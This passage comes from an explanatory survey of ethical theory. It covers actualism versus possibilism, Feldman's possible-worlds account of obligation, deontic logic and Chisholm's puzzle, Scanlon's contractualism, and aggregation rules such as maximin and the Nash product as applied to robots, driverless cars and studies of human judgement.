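| Accept and not write it (what would happen if he accepted) | −10 |

Philosophers known as actualists and possibilists disagree about whether Procrastinate should accept. In their simplest forms, the two views are:

- **Actualism.** An agent ought to do an action if and only if the agent can do it and what would happen if the agent did it is better than what would happen if the agent did any alternative.
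- **Possibilism.** An agent ought to do an action if and only if the agent can do it and it is part of the best course of action that the agent can follow from then on.

If Procrastinate accepted, the result would be −10, and if he declined, it would be 0. According to actualism, he ought to decline. According to possibilism, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, which is to accept and write the review.

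Both sides agree that he is able to write the review but wouldn't. They disagree about whether the fact that he wouldn't affects what he ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this question arises on any theory that gives us some reason to bring about good results, not just utilitarianism.

### The case against each side

Possibilism can require an agent to take a step that will lead to disaster. Suppose that Procrastinate has promised nothing yet, but a student will die if he agrees to help her and then does nothing. Possibilism still requires him to agree, even if it is certain that he won't help.

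Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply by distinguishing two kinds of duty. Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to agree and help. He also has a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to help, which explains why declining seems right. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves a problem, because Procrastinate may know that he isn't going to help. If that were enough to turn the conditional duty into an actual one, he would have a duty to decline, as actualists say. If it isn't enough, possibilism still requires him to agree, which leads to the student's death.

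Actualism has the opposite fault of letting people escape duties by having bad characters. A more conscientious professor would have a duty to accept the review, but Procrastinate doesn't, because he wouldn't write it. The same reasoning can even make murder obligatory. Suppose a man could easily kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will freely choose to kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

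Jackson and Pargetter give a partial answer by applying the actualist test to long courses of action as well as to single steps. If Procrastinate accepted and wrote the review, the result would be 10, so he ought to accept and write it. When he declines, he fails to do this, so he doesn't escape criticism. They treat choosing a set of options as separate from evaluating the options in it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say the right set depends on which question we want to answer.

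One objection is that Procrastinate now ought to decline and also ought to accept and write the review, and he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter themselves insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought. Their solution, which another post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), quotes, is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, this would no longer be true, and he would never have had a duty to decline. So he can act in a way that leaves no duty unfulfilled. This answers the objection, but it means giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. On their view, Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but it isn't the case that he ought to accept.

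Possibilism can also be too lenient towards bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson in which Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer's work. He could give to charity tomorrow either way, and the two plans are equally good, but he will give only if he reads Singer. According to possibilism, playing video games is neutral, because it belongs to one of his two best plans. Actualism requires him to read Singer.

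On a third group of views, called securitism, an agent's duties depend on what he can make sure of now. If a firm decision today would carry Procrastinate through to the end of the review, he ought to accept. If no decision he could make today would last until the book arrives, he ought to decline. Securitists think an agent should treat future choices he can't presently control like the choices of other people, planning around his own unreliability as he might plan around a colleague's. This is sensible advice, but the view still excuses people whose faults are so deeply rooted that no present decision would overcome them.

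### Feldman's best worlds

Feldman's solution, in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986), does away with lists of competing actions and compares whole possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might go, and it is accessible to an agent at a time if the agent can still bring it about. Roughly, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds in the best accessible worlds. In the exact definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an agent ought, as of time *t*, to see to it that *p* if and only if:

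- *p* holds in some world accessible to the agent at *t*; and
- no accessible world in which *p* is false is as good as that world or better.

The phrase "as of time *t*" is needed because people lose options as time passes. Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, describes a teacher who has promised to give her students a list on Wednesday but arrives without one. If "ought" implies "can", it is false on Wednesday that she ought to give them the list, which seems to excuse her too easily. Goldman answers that she had the duty as of Tuesday night, when she could still have prepared the list. In Feldman's terms, some worlds in which the students get their list were accessible on Tuesday but not on Wednesday.

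The definition solves Castañeda's problem. Tom has four accessible worlds, worth 10, 6, 6 and 0. In the best one, the window is open and the door is shut. Every world in which the window stays shut or the door stays open is worse, so he ought to open the window, he ought to shut the door, and he ought to do both. The definition doesn't require opening the window to be better than shutting the door. Opening the window *while leaving the door open* is forbidden, because it doesn't happen in the best world.

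In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman call views with this structure "maximalism". On these views, we evaluate only the longest courses of action open to an agent, and shorter actions get their status from the longer ones that contain them. Cohen and Timmerman contrast maximalism with "omnism", on which we evaluate every action by its own results.

Feldman's theory is a form of possibilism. As long as Procrastinate can still write the review, the world worth 10 is accessible to him, so he ought to accept and he ought to write. A friend who knows him well would surely advise him to decline, and some actualists treat this as evidence that he ought to decline. Feldman answers that giving advice is an action with its own consequences, and that the best advice may be false. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives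 depend on his turning right. He ought to turn right, but we shouldn't tell him to. Similarly, Procrastinate's friend can't make him write the review, and can do the most good by telling him to decline.

This shows that good advice can differ from the truth about someone's duty. The point is less convincing when Procrastinate is deciding for himself, since he can hardly give himself advice that he believes to be false.

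The exact definition also gives results when there is no best world. In the earlier case of the medicine that gains strength in storage, every world in which the robot never gives the medicine is worse than the one in which it does so on day 1, so the robot ought to give it on some day. But the robot also ought not to give it on day 1, because day 2 is better, or on day 2, because day 3 is better, and so on for every day. The robot can fulfil any finite number of these duties together, but not all of them. Feldman's definition improves on the earlier verdict that every option is forbidden, but it doesn't remove the difficulty.

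### The logical laws that each theory obeys

Actualists don't all accept the same biconditional, and small differences in wording have large effects. Nair (2022) compares three versions in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism* (*Utilitas*). All three judge an action by what would happen if the agent did it, and count one action as an alternative to another if the agent can do the first but can't do both.

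- **Better than not.** An action is obligatory if and only if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it. Johan Gustafsson attributes this view to Jeremy Bentham, though the attribution is controversial.
- **Better than the alternatives.** An action is obligatory if and only if its outcome is better than that of every alternative. Nair attributes this version to Moore.
- **Not worse than the alternatives.** An action is permissible if and only if its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. This version appears in recent work.

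To compare the three theories, Nair adds that an action is obligatory if and only if leaving it undone is not permissible. With this addition, the theories imply the following about Procrastinate.

| | Accept | Decline | Accept and write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than not | Forbidden | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Better than the alternatives | Neutral | Neutral | Obligatory |
| Not worse than the alternatives | Obligatory and forbidden | Obligatory and forbidden | Obligatory |

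The strange results in the last row come from the two-way test. Accepting isn't permissible, because declining has a better outcome. Declining isn't permissible either, because accepting and writing has a better outcome. Since neither is permissible, and each is the failure to do the other, both are also obligatory.

Nair then checks the theories against several principles of deontic logic. "Inheritance", a rule of standard deontic logic, means that an agent who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it requires. "Agglomeration" means that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. "No conflicts" means that an agent can do both of any two things that he or she ought to do. The table adds Feldman's theory for comparison.

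| | Inheritance | Agglomeration | No conflicts | What is obligatory is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than not | No | No | No | Yes |
| Better than the alternatives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not worse than the alternatives | No | No | No | No |
| Feldman (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Feldman's definition ensures that his theory obeys all four. If an agent ought to see to *p* and to *q*, then both hold in some accessible world and in every accessible world at least as good as that one. Anything that *p* and *q* together require also holds in those worlds.

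Earlier writers had claimed that actualists must give up agglomeration and the ban on conflicts. Nair's comparison shows that actualists who accept Moore's version need only give up inheritance. Nair counts this in Moore's favour but regards the loss of inheritance as a real drawback. The first table shows why. On Moore's version, Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, yet he is permitted to decline, and declining would make it impossible for him to do what he ought.

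The "better than not" version has a further problem because it treats all the alternatives to an act as one. Suppose that a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and that he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. Gambling is better than what would happen otherwise, so on this version it is obligatory, even though he could go to work. On Moore's version gambling isn't obligatory, because going to work is better.

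Standard deontic logic favours possibilism, because it includes inheritance, which is incompatible with all three actualist theories. But Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, argues that this doesn't refute actualism, because moral arguments can give us reason to revise a logic of duty, just as logic can give us reason to revise a moral theory. Lou Goble had already shown in 1990 that actualism can have a consistent logic of its own. In simplified form, something is obligatory in Goble's logic if the most similar worlds where it happens are better than the most similar worlds where it doesn't.

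### Duties that arise from breaking a duty

Some duties apply only to people who have failed in another duty. Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise, for example, although it would have been better to keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they are surprisingly hard to express in deontic logic. His puzzle consists of four sentences:

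1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Problems arise when we translate "if". The simplest translation is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false.

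Sentences 3 and 4 imply that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. If sentence 2 means "it ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them", then sentence 1 and the principle of distribution imply that he ought to tell them. Having both duties contradicts the no-conflicts principle. If sentence 2 instead means "if he goes, then it ought to be that he tells them", there is no contradiction, but the sentence is true simply because Jones doesn't go. "If he goes, he ought to burn their house down" is true for the same reason. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) reject the material conditional because it makes a conditional duty true whenever its condition is false.

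Logicians have therefore introduced special symbols for conditional duties. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* argues that the two main kinds of symbol each capture only part of what such duties involve. It argues that resolving the puzzle also requires accounting for time and distinguishing conditional duties from actual ones.

Feldman's approach can do both. To find out what Jones ought to do if he doesn't go, we ignore the accessible worlds in which he goes and look for the best of the rest. Suppose that the worlds have these values:

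| | Tells them he is coming | Doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | 10 | 8 |
| Doesn't go | −5 | 0 |

While Jones can still go, he ought to go and tell them. He also has a conditional duty not to tell them if he doesn't go, because 0 is better than −5. There is no contradiction, because the conditional duty doesn't become an actual one merely because he isn't going to go. It becomes actual once he has missed the last bus and can no longer go. Only the bottom row of the table is then accessible, so he ought not to tell them he is coming. (The definition also implies that, as of then, he ought not to go, since he doesn't go in any accessible world. One could avoid this by limiting duties to things that the agent can still prevent.)

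The explanation works less well if Jones has to telephone before the bus leaves. He can still go then, so he ought to call and say that he is coming. But he won't go, and his neighbours will wait for him instead of finding other help. This is the same situation as Professor Procrastinate's, with the phone call in place of accepting the invitation. Possibilists have to say that Jones ought to call, and actualists that he ought not to. Attaching times to duties solves the puzzle only when the agent can no longer fulfil the first duty.

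Michael McKinsey proposed in 1979 that an agent can have several levels of duty at once. Suppose Ben can press nothing or press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively, and he presses the third. On McKinsey's theory, he has failed in a primary duty to press nothing, a secondary duty to press the first button and a tertiary duty to press the second. If he had pressed nothing, he would have had only the primary duty. The theory captures the idea that some wrong actions are worse than others, which is lost if we just classify pressing any of the buttons as "forbidden".

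Engesser and Ciabattoni take a more practical approach in their Lightweight Deontic Logic. A system's designer writes in each conditional duty separately, such as "telling is obligatory, given going". A single rule lets the system infer the duty when its condition is true. When the condition is false, nothing follows from that item. In Jones's case, the system would infer that he ought to go and that he is forbidden to tell his neighbours he is coming. It wouldn't infer that he ought to tell them, because he doesn't go.

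The logic also keeps duties simple. Each duty concerns a single thing, so "Tom ought to open the window and shut the door" has to become two separate duties. An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without making the system inconsistent, which leaves the question of what to do when duties conflict. Engesser and Ciabattoni answer it by giving each norm a weight and choosing the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose that Jones's duty to go has weight 5 and each of the two conditional norms about telling has weight 2. The totals are:

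| | Tells them he is coming | Doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't go | 7 | 5 |

Jones does best to go and tell them. If he doesn't go, he does better to keep quiet. This second result holds for any positive weights, because breaking two duties is always worse than breaking only the first. With more norms, the designer has to choose the weights carefully.

This rule is a utilitarian kind of condition that minimises violations instead of unhappiness, and it too needs a set of alternatives. Engesser and Ciabattoni's method requires the designer to divide the relevant facts into those that are fixed and those the agent controls. The alternatives are then complete combinations of the things the agent controls, as Goldman recommended for Jones in the tunnel. If the designer lists going as something Jones controls, as a possibilist would, the best decision is to go and tell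 his neighbours. If the designer predicts that he will stay at home and lists this as fixed, as an actualist would, the best decision is not to tell them.

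## Contractualism as a biconditional

Utilitarians add up benefits across people, so a large gain for patient A can make up for smaller losses to B and C. Contractualists reject this addition and hold that an action is acceptable if we can justify it to each person separately. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau developed the idea of morality as a contract, which goes back to Plato. Most current discussion starts from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who set out his theory in the essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982) and the book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

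### Scanlon's formula and its quantifiers

In Scanlon's formula, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Scanlon writes "if" but intends the biconditional "if and only if". In the survey *Contractualism*, Suikkanen describes the theory as the view that acts are right insofar as the principles no one could reasonably reject authorise them, and wrong insofar as those principles forbid them.

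The formula covers acts, sets of principles and persons. Let us say that a set of principles *survives* if and only if, for every person *p*, *p* could not reasonably reject it. As in Moore's criterion, "any" can mean "every" or "some", so Scanlon's formula has two readings:

- **Every.** An act *x* is forbidden if and only if every surviving set disallows *x*.
- **Some.** An act *x* is forbidden if and only if at least one surviving set disallows *x*.

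Let R(*p*, *S*) mean that person *p* could reasonably reject the set *S*, and let D(*S*, *x*) mean that *S* disallows *x*. On the first reading, *x* is forbidden ↔ ∀*S* [∀*p* ¬R(*p*, *S*) → D(*S*, *x*)]. On the second, *x* is forbidden ↔ ∃*S* [∀*p* ¬R(*p*, *S*) ∧ D(*S*, *x*)].

The readings agree if there is exactly one set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. But suppose a new country has no traffic rules yet, and two codes differ only in whether drivers must keep left or right. Each code burdens everyone to the same degree, so it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject one and not the other. The results below assume that a driver can only keep left or keep right.

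| Surviving codes | "Every" reading | "Some" reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep left" only | Left obligatory, right forbidden | Left obligatory, right forbidden |
| Both codes | Both neutral | Both forbidden |
| Neither code | Both forbidden | Both neutral |

The last row looks odd because a statement about every member of an empty collection is trivially true. So if no set survives, it is true that every surviving set disallows every act.

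The "every" reading is better, since it doesn't count drivers as acting wrongly merely because there are two good ways to organise traffic. The British philosopher Derek Parfit used it in a related formula, on which an act is wrong unless *some* principle that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept permits it. But the reading also has a drawback, because it permits one driver to keep left while an oncoming driver keeps right, which puts them both on the same side of the road.

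The best remedy is to reconsider whether both codes survive. Suikkanen argues that we should compare principles in worlds where most people accept them but some don't. One reason comes from Parfit's example of a principle that forbids violence as long as nobody endorses violent rules, but otherwise requires its followers to kill as many people as possible. It does no harm if everyone accepts it, but terrible harm otherwise. "Keep left, whatever others do" has a milder form of the same fault. People could reasonably reject it in favour of "keep to the side that most others use", which works even when acceptance is incomplete.

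Scanlon also has a tie-breaking rule. If the strongest objections to two principles are equally strong, we prefer the principle that fewer people object to that strongly. If those numbers are equal too, we compare the next strongest objections, and so on. This settles many cases, but "keep left" and "keep right" are mirror images, so they tie at every step.

### Conditions for obligatory and neutral acts

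Scanlon's formula covers only wrong acts. On the "every" reading, the full set of biconditionals is:

- *x* is obligatory if and only if every surviving set disallows every alternative to *x*;
- *x* is forbidden if and only if every surviving set disallows *x*;
- *x* is neutral if and only if at least one surviving set allows *x* and at least one surviving set allows some alternative to *x*.

The third condition holds exactly when the first two fail, so every act has a status. To ensure that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, we have to assume that at least one surviving set allows at least one of the agent's options.

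In the third condition, one set may allow *x* while a different set allows its alternative. If both traffic codes are acceptable, keeping left is neutral, although one code makes it obligatory and the other forbids it. An act can therefore be neutral even if no acceptable code treats it as neutral.

The assumption about surviving sets is not trivial either. In Peter Vallentyne's example, Smith promises to call his wife at five, forgets, and promises to call Jones at the same time. A code that requires people to keep every promise forbids each call because it would prevent the other. Suikkanen shows how such a code might survive. Jones could object that a code favouring the wife denies him equal standing, and she could object likewise to a code favouring Jones. But one could also hold that anyone may reasonably reject a code that leaves people with no permissible option. The choice between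 these views depends on what counts as a reasonable objection.

### What makes a rejection reasonable

Scanlon needs the word "reasonably" because some people accept mistreatment. If an act were right whenever the people it affected accepted it, it would be right to mistreat anyone too modest to complain. Such people could still reasonably reject the principles that permit their mistreatment, even if they never do.

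Suikkanen reconstructs the test for a principle in several steps. Suppose a prank mildly amuses the prankster and does little harm to someone who suffers it once, but seriously harms people who suffer it repeatedly. We compare a principle that permits the prank with one that forbids it by working out what sort of life each person would have if people generally accepted each principle. The burdens each person would bear give them reasons to object, and we compare the strongest objection to each principle. The principle forbidding the prank passes the test because nobody would lose more than a little amusement under it, while repeated victims would bear a serious burden if the prank were permitted.

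Scanlon limits the reasons people can give for rejecting a principle. They can't object that it permits wrong acts, since the theory is supposed to explain which acts are wrong. And they can appeal only to burdens in their own lives, not to a total over many people. He illustrates the second limit with Jones, a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room while millions watch the World Cup final. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Each viewer would lose only those fifteen minutes of football, and can't add other viewers' losses to their own. So we must rescue Jones, however many people are watching.

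Many readers accept contractualism's verdict about Jones but not its verdicts in other cases with the same structure. If we can save either one person from death or a great many people from paralysis, the person facing death has the strongest individual objection, so the theory seems to require us to save that person however large the group is.

The formula's verdicts also depend on who counts as a person in "for every person *p*". A dog can't object to anything, so if only beings that can object can have a reason to object, no dog could reasonably reject a principle that permits people to boil dogs alive. Dog lovers could, but then the dog's suffering would matter only because it upsets them. Scanlon suggested letting trustees object on behalf of beings that can't speak for themselves. This gives the right verdict about the dog, but we have to decide which beings get a trustee before we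 can apply the formula.

### The charges of circularity and redundancy

By 2005 more than fifteen philosophers had objected that Scanlon's formula is redundant. Suikkanen, who builds on a list by Nicholas Southwood, distinguishes several versions of the objection.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that Scanlon gets the order of explanation backwards. In her view, people would agree to disallow certain conduct because it is plainly wrong, and their agreement doesn't make it wrong. The theory would be circular if an act's wrongness were a reason to reject a principle that permits it, but Scanlon excludes that reason. The victim of an assault can object to the pain and the loss of control, but not to the wrongness of the assault. The right-hand side of the biconditional then contains no deontic terms, although "reasonably" is evaluative.

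Colin McGinn and Simon Blackburn argue that even if contractualism's explanation of wrongness isn't circular, there is always a shorter one. McGinn says that hurting infants is wrong because pain is bad, whatever infants could reasonably object to. Blackburn asks why, if people can reject a principle because it leads to vast inequalities of wealth, the inequalities themselves aren't what is wrong with it. Scanlon conceded in 2004 that ordinary features like these are what make acts wrong. His defenders add that contractualism explains *why* they do, since they give people reason to reject principles. The objection can't show that the biconditional is false, because "A if and only if B" can be true whether A explains B, B explains A or something else explains both.

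Brad Hooker raises a worry that does affect the biconditional. If contractualists count only the objections of people who recognise certain moral distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, they can't claim to have derived those distinctions from the contract, because they have already put them into it. Suikkanen replies that contractualists can count everyone's objections, so they don't need to select people on moral grounds.

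This is a fair reply, but moral views can also enter through the weights given to different burdens. In the earlier case of the innocent person whose organs would save five others, everyone's strongest objection is that they would die, so Scanlon's tie-break would favour the principle under which fewer people die. Suikkanen shows that contractualists can avoid this result by holding that being killed is a greater burden than being left to die. The same method can produce almost any verdict. For example, if receiving a typed thank-you note is a serious burden, typing thank-you notes will be forbidden. He concludes that for every plausible ethical view there is a version of contractualism with the same extension.

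Suikkanen regards this flexibility as a strength, because a counterexample can refute one version of contractualism without refuting the general framework. But the framework alone does not determine which acts are right or wrong. Feldman's method of testing a theory against cases works only on a version with weights fixed in advance, because adjusting them after seeing the case makes the test uninformative.

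Southwood objects that the contractors' agreement does nothing in Scanlon's theory, because the strength of everyone's reasons already determines which principles survive. In Southwood's alternative, an act is forbidden if and only if we would all agree to live by a code that forbids it, supposing we were perfectly rational in deliberating together and had to choose a common code. This makes what is forbidden depend on the agreement, but it also makes the outcome of the agreement very hard to predict. Suikkanen accepts that contracts play no part in many versions of "contractualism", but points out that consequentialists likewise start from a theory of what is valuable.

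A final version of the charge is about motives. Scanlon held that following these principles lets us stand in a valuable relationship of mutual recognition with others. Critics answer that when people are starving, their hunger is reason enough to help. Contractualists can accept that both the hunger and the value of this relationship are reasons to help.

### Opposite verdicts in the medicine case

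If we treat each option in the medicine case as a principle for cases of this kind, the numbers show how well each patient does under that principle. We still need a way to measure the strength of an objection, and Scanlon's formula is compatible with more than one.

One possibility is that the person a principle leaves worst off has the strongest objection. The surviving principle is then the one with the highest minimum benefit. This rule, called maximin, is best known from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would choose it for the basic institutions of society if they didn't know what position they would occupy. Alternatively, the strength of an objection may depend on how much the person loses compared with their own best option. The surviving principle is then the one whose largest individual loss is smallest.

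| | Benefits to A, B, C | Lowest benefit | Losses of A, B, C | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 12, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 8, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Option 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 12, 4, 4 | 12 |

The first measure makes option 2 obligatory and the others forbidden. The second makes option 1 obligatory, as utilitarianism does. Both measures respect Scanlon's limits, because they compare individuals one at a time and never add up burdens across people. His informal statement of the theory doesn't determine whether the robot must divide the medicine evenly or give A the larger share.

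The choice of measure also affects a well-known objection. Parfit imagines a man called Blue and a large group of people who all face 100 weeks of pain. We can spare Blue all 100 weeks or spare each member of the group 10 weeks. Parfit thinks we should help the group if it is large enough, but that Scanlon's theory can't allow this because Blue's objection is always stronger. He is right about the theory if we measure losses, since Blue would lose 100 weeks of relief and each of the others only 10. But if we measure how badly off people end up, the strongest objections tie, because someone suffers for 100 weeks whichever option we choose. Scanlon's tie-break then favours helping the group, since that leaves only Blue with 100 weeks of pain.

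Both measures have problems. Under maximin, gains to better-off people make no difference. If option 1 gave A 1,000 points and B and C 3.9 points each, the robot would still have to choose option 2. The measure of losses depends on options that nobody takes. Suppose the robot could also give B 12 points and A and C 1 each. B's best option is now worth 12, so B loses 11 under option 1, while the largest loss under option 2 is still 8. Option 2 becomes obligatory, although neither it nor option 1 has changed.

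One can also measure losses as proportions. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier proposed that rational bargainers would minimise the largest *relative concession*, which is (*u*# − *u*) / (*u*# − *u*\*). Here *u*# is the most a person could claim, *u* is what the person gets and *u*\* is what the person would have without an agreement. Under option 1, B and C each concede (4 − 1) / (4 − 0), or three quarters of what they could have claimed. Under option 2, A concedes (12 − 4) / (12 − 0), or two thirds. This formula therefore favours option 2, although A's loss in points is much larger. (Gauthier meant it for joint ventures in which people's shares reflect their contributions, and the patients contribute nothing.)

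It can also matter when people raise their objections. Johann Frick describes a choice between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die. The first saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If we consider objections after the event, about a thousand dead children have a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg, so we must use the first vaccine. If we consider them beforehand, each child has good reason to prefer the second. Suikkanen reports that both approaches have defenders.

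### Programs that look for an agreement

A program can't apply "no one could reasonably reject" until someone has chosen one of these measures. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin for driverless cars that can't avoid a collision. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre with the highest minimum chance. If braking gives two people a 50 per cent chance each, and swerving gives them 90 and 30 per cent, the car brakes.

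Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogues on moral theories*, developed a more general framework in which software agents propose moral theories to one another. A theory is a set of rules with an order of priority, and it has a utility for each agent. A dialogue starts from an existing theory. At each step the agents make proposals, and a fixed rule selects one as the new theory. The paper contains proofs and an invented example about taxes, but no experiment.

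| | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Subsidies for the poor, severe penalties for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Subsidies for the poor, shorter sentences for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Amnesty for tax evaders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The agents adopt the severe penalties if they maximise total utility and the shorter sentences if they use maximin. Governatori and colleagues add that a "Pareto" rule selects the amnesty. But all three proposals are Pareto optimal by their own definition, which requires that no other proposal is better for someone and worse for nobody. The amnesty is the only proposal that leaves nobody worse off than under the existing rules. Requiring this protects whatever people already have, including the high earner's advantage.

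The framework also shows how easily a formal definition can depart from the idea behind it. Rawls's choosers are impartial because they don't know who they will be. Governatori and colleagues represent an impartial choice as a random draw in which every proposal has the same chance. Such a draw favours nobody, but it is as likely to select a terrible theory as a good one.

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) applies Rawls's idea to systems that plan a series of actions under uncertainty. The planner looks for the plan that best achieves its task among those that satisfy a moral constraint. The designer lists the moral community, everyone whose interests count. For a car merging into another lane, this might include other motorists, cyclists and pedestrians. The designer then chooses which facts to hide behind a "veil of ignorance".

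The constraint compares the expected value V(*s*) for the system in a state *s* with the expected value V*ᵢ*(*sᵢ*) for a community member *i* in a state *sᵢ*. A plan is permissible if and only if |V(*s*) − V*ᵢ*(*sᵢ*)| ≤ τ for every member and every pair of states that match in all respects outside the veil. The designer sets the tolerance τ. In effect, the car must not do much better or worse than another road user in the same position apart from the hidden facts.

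This constraint requires equal treatment, but it is weaker than maximin because it can permit a plan that helps no one. If we adapt it to compare the three patients with one another, the gap between the best-off and the worst-off is 11 under option 1 and 0 under options 2 and 3. With a tolerance of 2, the robot may either divide the medicine evenly or leave it in the cupboard. Only the robot's separate aim of benefiting patients would then rule out option 3. If the tolerance is too small, there may be no permissible plan. Nashed and colleagues also warn that the computation needed for constraints of this type can grow exponentially with the size of the moral community.

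### Sums against products

The Nash product, a rule from bargaining theory, lies between adding up benefits and looking only at the worst-off. The rule is to multiply the parties' gains and choose the option with the largest product. In the medicine case, option 1 has the higher sum (12 + 1 + 1 = 14, against 4 + 4 + 4 = 12), but option 2 has the higher product (4 × 4 × 4 = 64, against 12 × 1 × 1 = 12). Multiplication penalises options that leave someone with very little, and an option that gives anyone nothing scores zero.

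The product and maximin can select different options. In the tax example, the product is 0 for the severe penalties, 8 for the shorter sentences and 9 for the amnesty, so it selects the amnesty, which maximin rules out. The product also has the technical advantage that rescaling one person's numbers doesn't change the ranking. If we measured A's benefits in units half the size, all of A's numbers would double, and so would every product. The same rescaling can change the ranking by sum or by minimum, so both of those methods require a common scale for everyone.

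Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compare the sum, the product and maximin using a single number α that measures aversion to inequality. The sum corresponds to α = 0, the Nash product to α = 1 and maximin to infinite α. For values between 0 and 1, we raise each benefit to the power 1 − α before adding. In the medicine case, the verdict changes from option 1 to option 2 at about α = 0.24, so a fairly mild aversion to inequality is enough to favour the even division.

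They also tested which rule matches people's judgements. American participants imagined that a local health department was considering three proposals for three groups of equal size, and chose the one that was the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waiting or travel times, cut the cost of a medical visit or lengthened lives. In one scenario, the proposals reduced the groups' costs by these amounts:

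| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal 2 has the highest sum, and proposal 3 has the highest product. The main study used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagree, each in four contexts and with three answers, for a total of 216 answers per condition. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers. The others saw a chart in which the area of the bars represented the sum, a chart in which the volume of a box represented the product, or both.

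| | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| With charts (range over three conditions) | 145–165 of 216 (67–76%) | 24–38 of 216 (11–18%) |

Participants chose the sum's proposal less often than the roughly 33 per cent expected from guessing, even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see. They also preferred the product's proposals to those of maximin, and to those of a modified sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty, as long as the two rules disagreed. Moore and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and its answers favoured the product even more strongly than people's did.

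The results are good evidence that people don't just add up benefits, but weaker evidence that they multiply them. In control scenarios, where the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, participants who saw just the numbers chose it in only 56 of 132 answers (42 per cent), compared with 64 to 76 per cent for those who saw charts. Many people who saw only numbers must have been guessing or using some other rule, such as a preference for equal amounts. Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone was multiplying in their head. The wording may also have favoured the proposal with the highest product, because "compromise" suggests a result that every group can accept. A participant who thought proposal 3 was the best compromise might still have thought proposal 2 was the right choice.

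Earlier experimental results are more mixed. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Justin Bruner in which participants preferred the highest total to the highest minimum. People may therefore dislike both extremes, and the Nash product lies between them.

The sum rule and the product rule seldom disagree in existing collections of moral problems. They gave different answers in 0.7 per cent of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a project that collects judgements about driverless-car accidents, and in about 1.5 per cent of nearly 99,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action and weighs them by adding. Moore and colleagues point out that even a small percentage can amount to many decisions once automated systems make them.

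### Agreement without negotiation

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use bargaining to explain how people make moral judgements. They start from the idea that an ideal moral judgement is one that rational bargainers would agree to. Real negotiation takes time and effort, so people use shortcuts. They may imagine how a negotiation would go, or settle on a general standard and reuse it. On this view, following a rule against lying and weighing up everyone's welfare are both ways to approximate an agreement that take less effort than negotiating.

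Their main example of an agreement is again the Nash product. Suppose two people have ten tokens to divide, and each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is highest, at $20, if the second person takes everything, but the first has no reason to agree to that. The product is highest if each takes five tokens, which gives them $5 and $10. The total is only $15, but Levine and colleagues think most people would find this division fairer.

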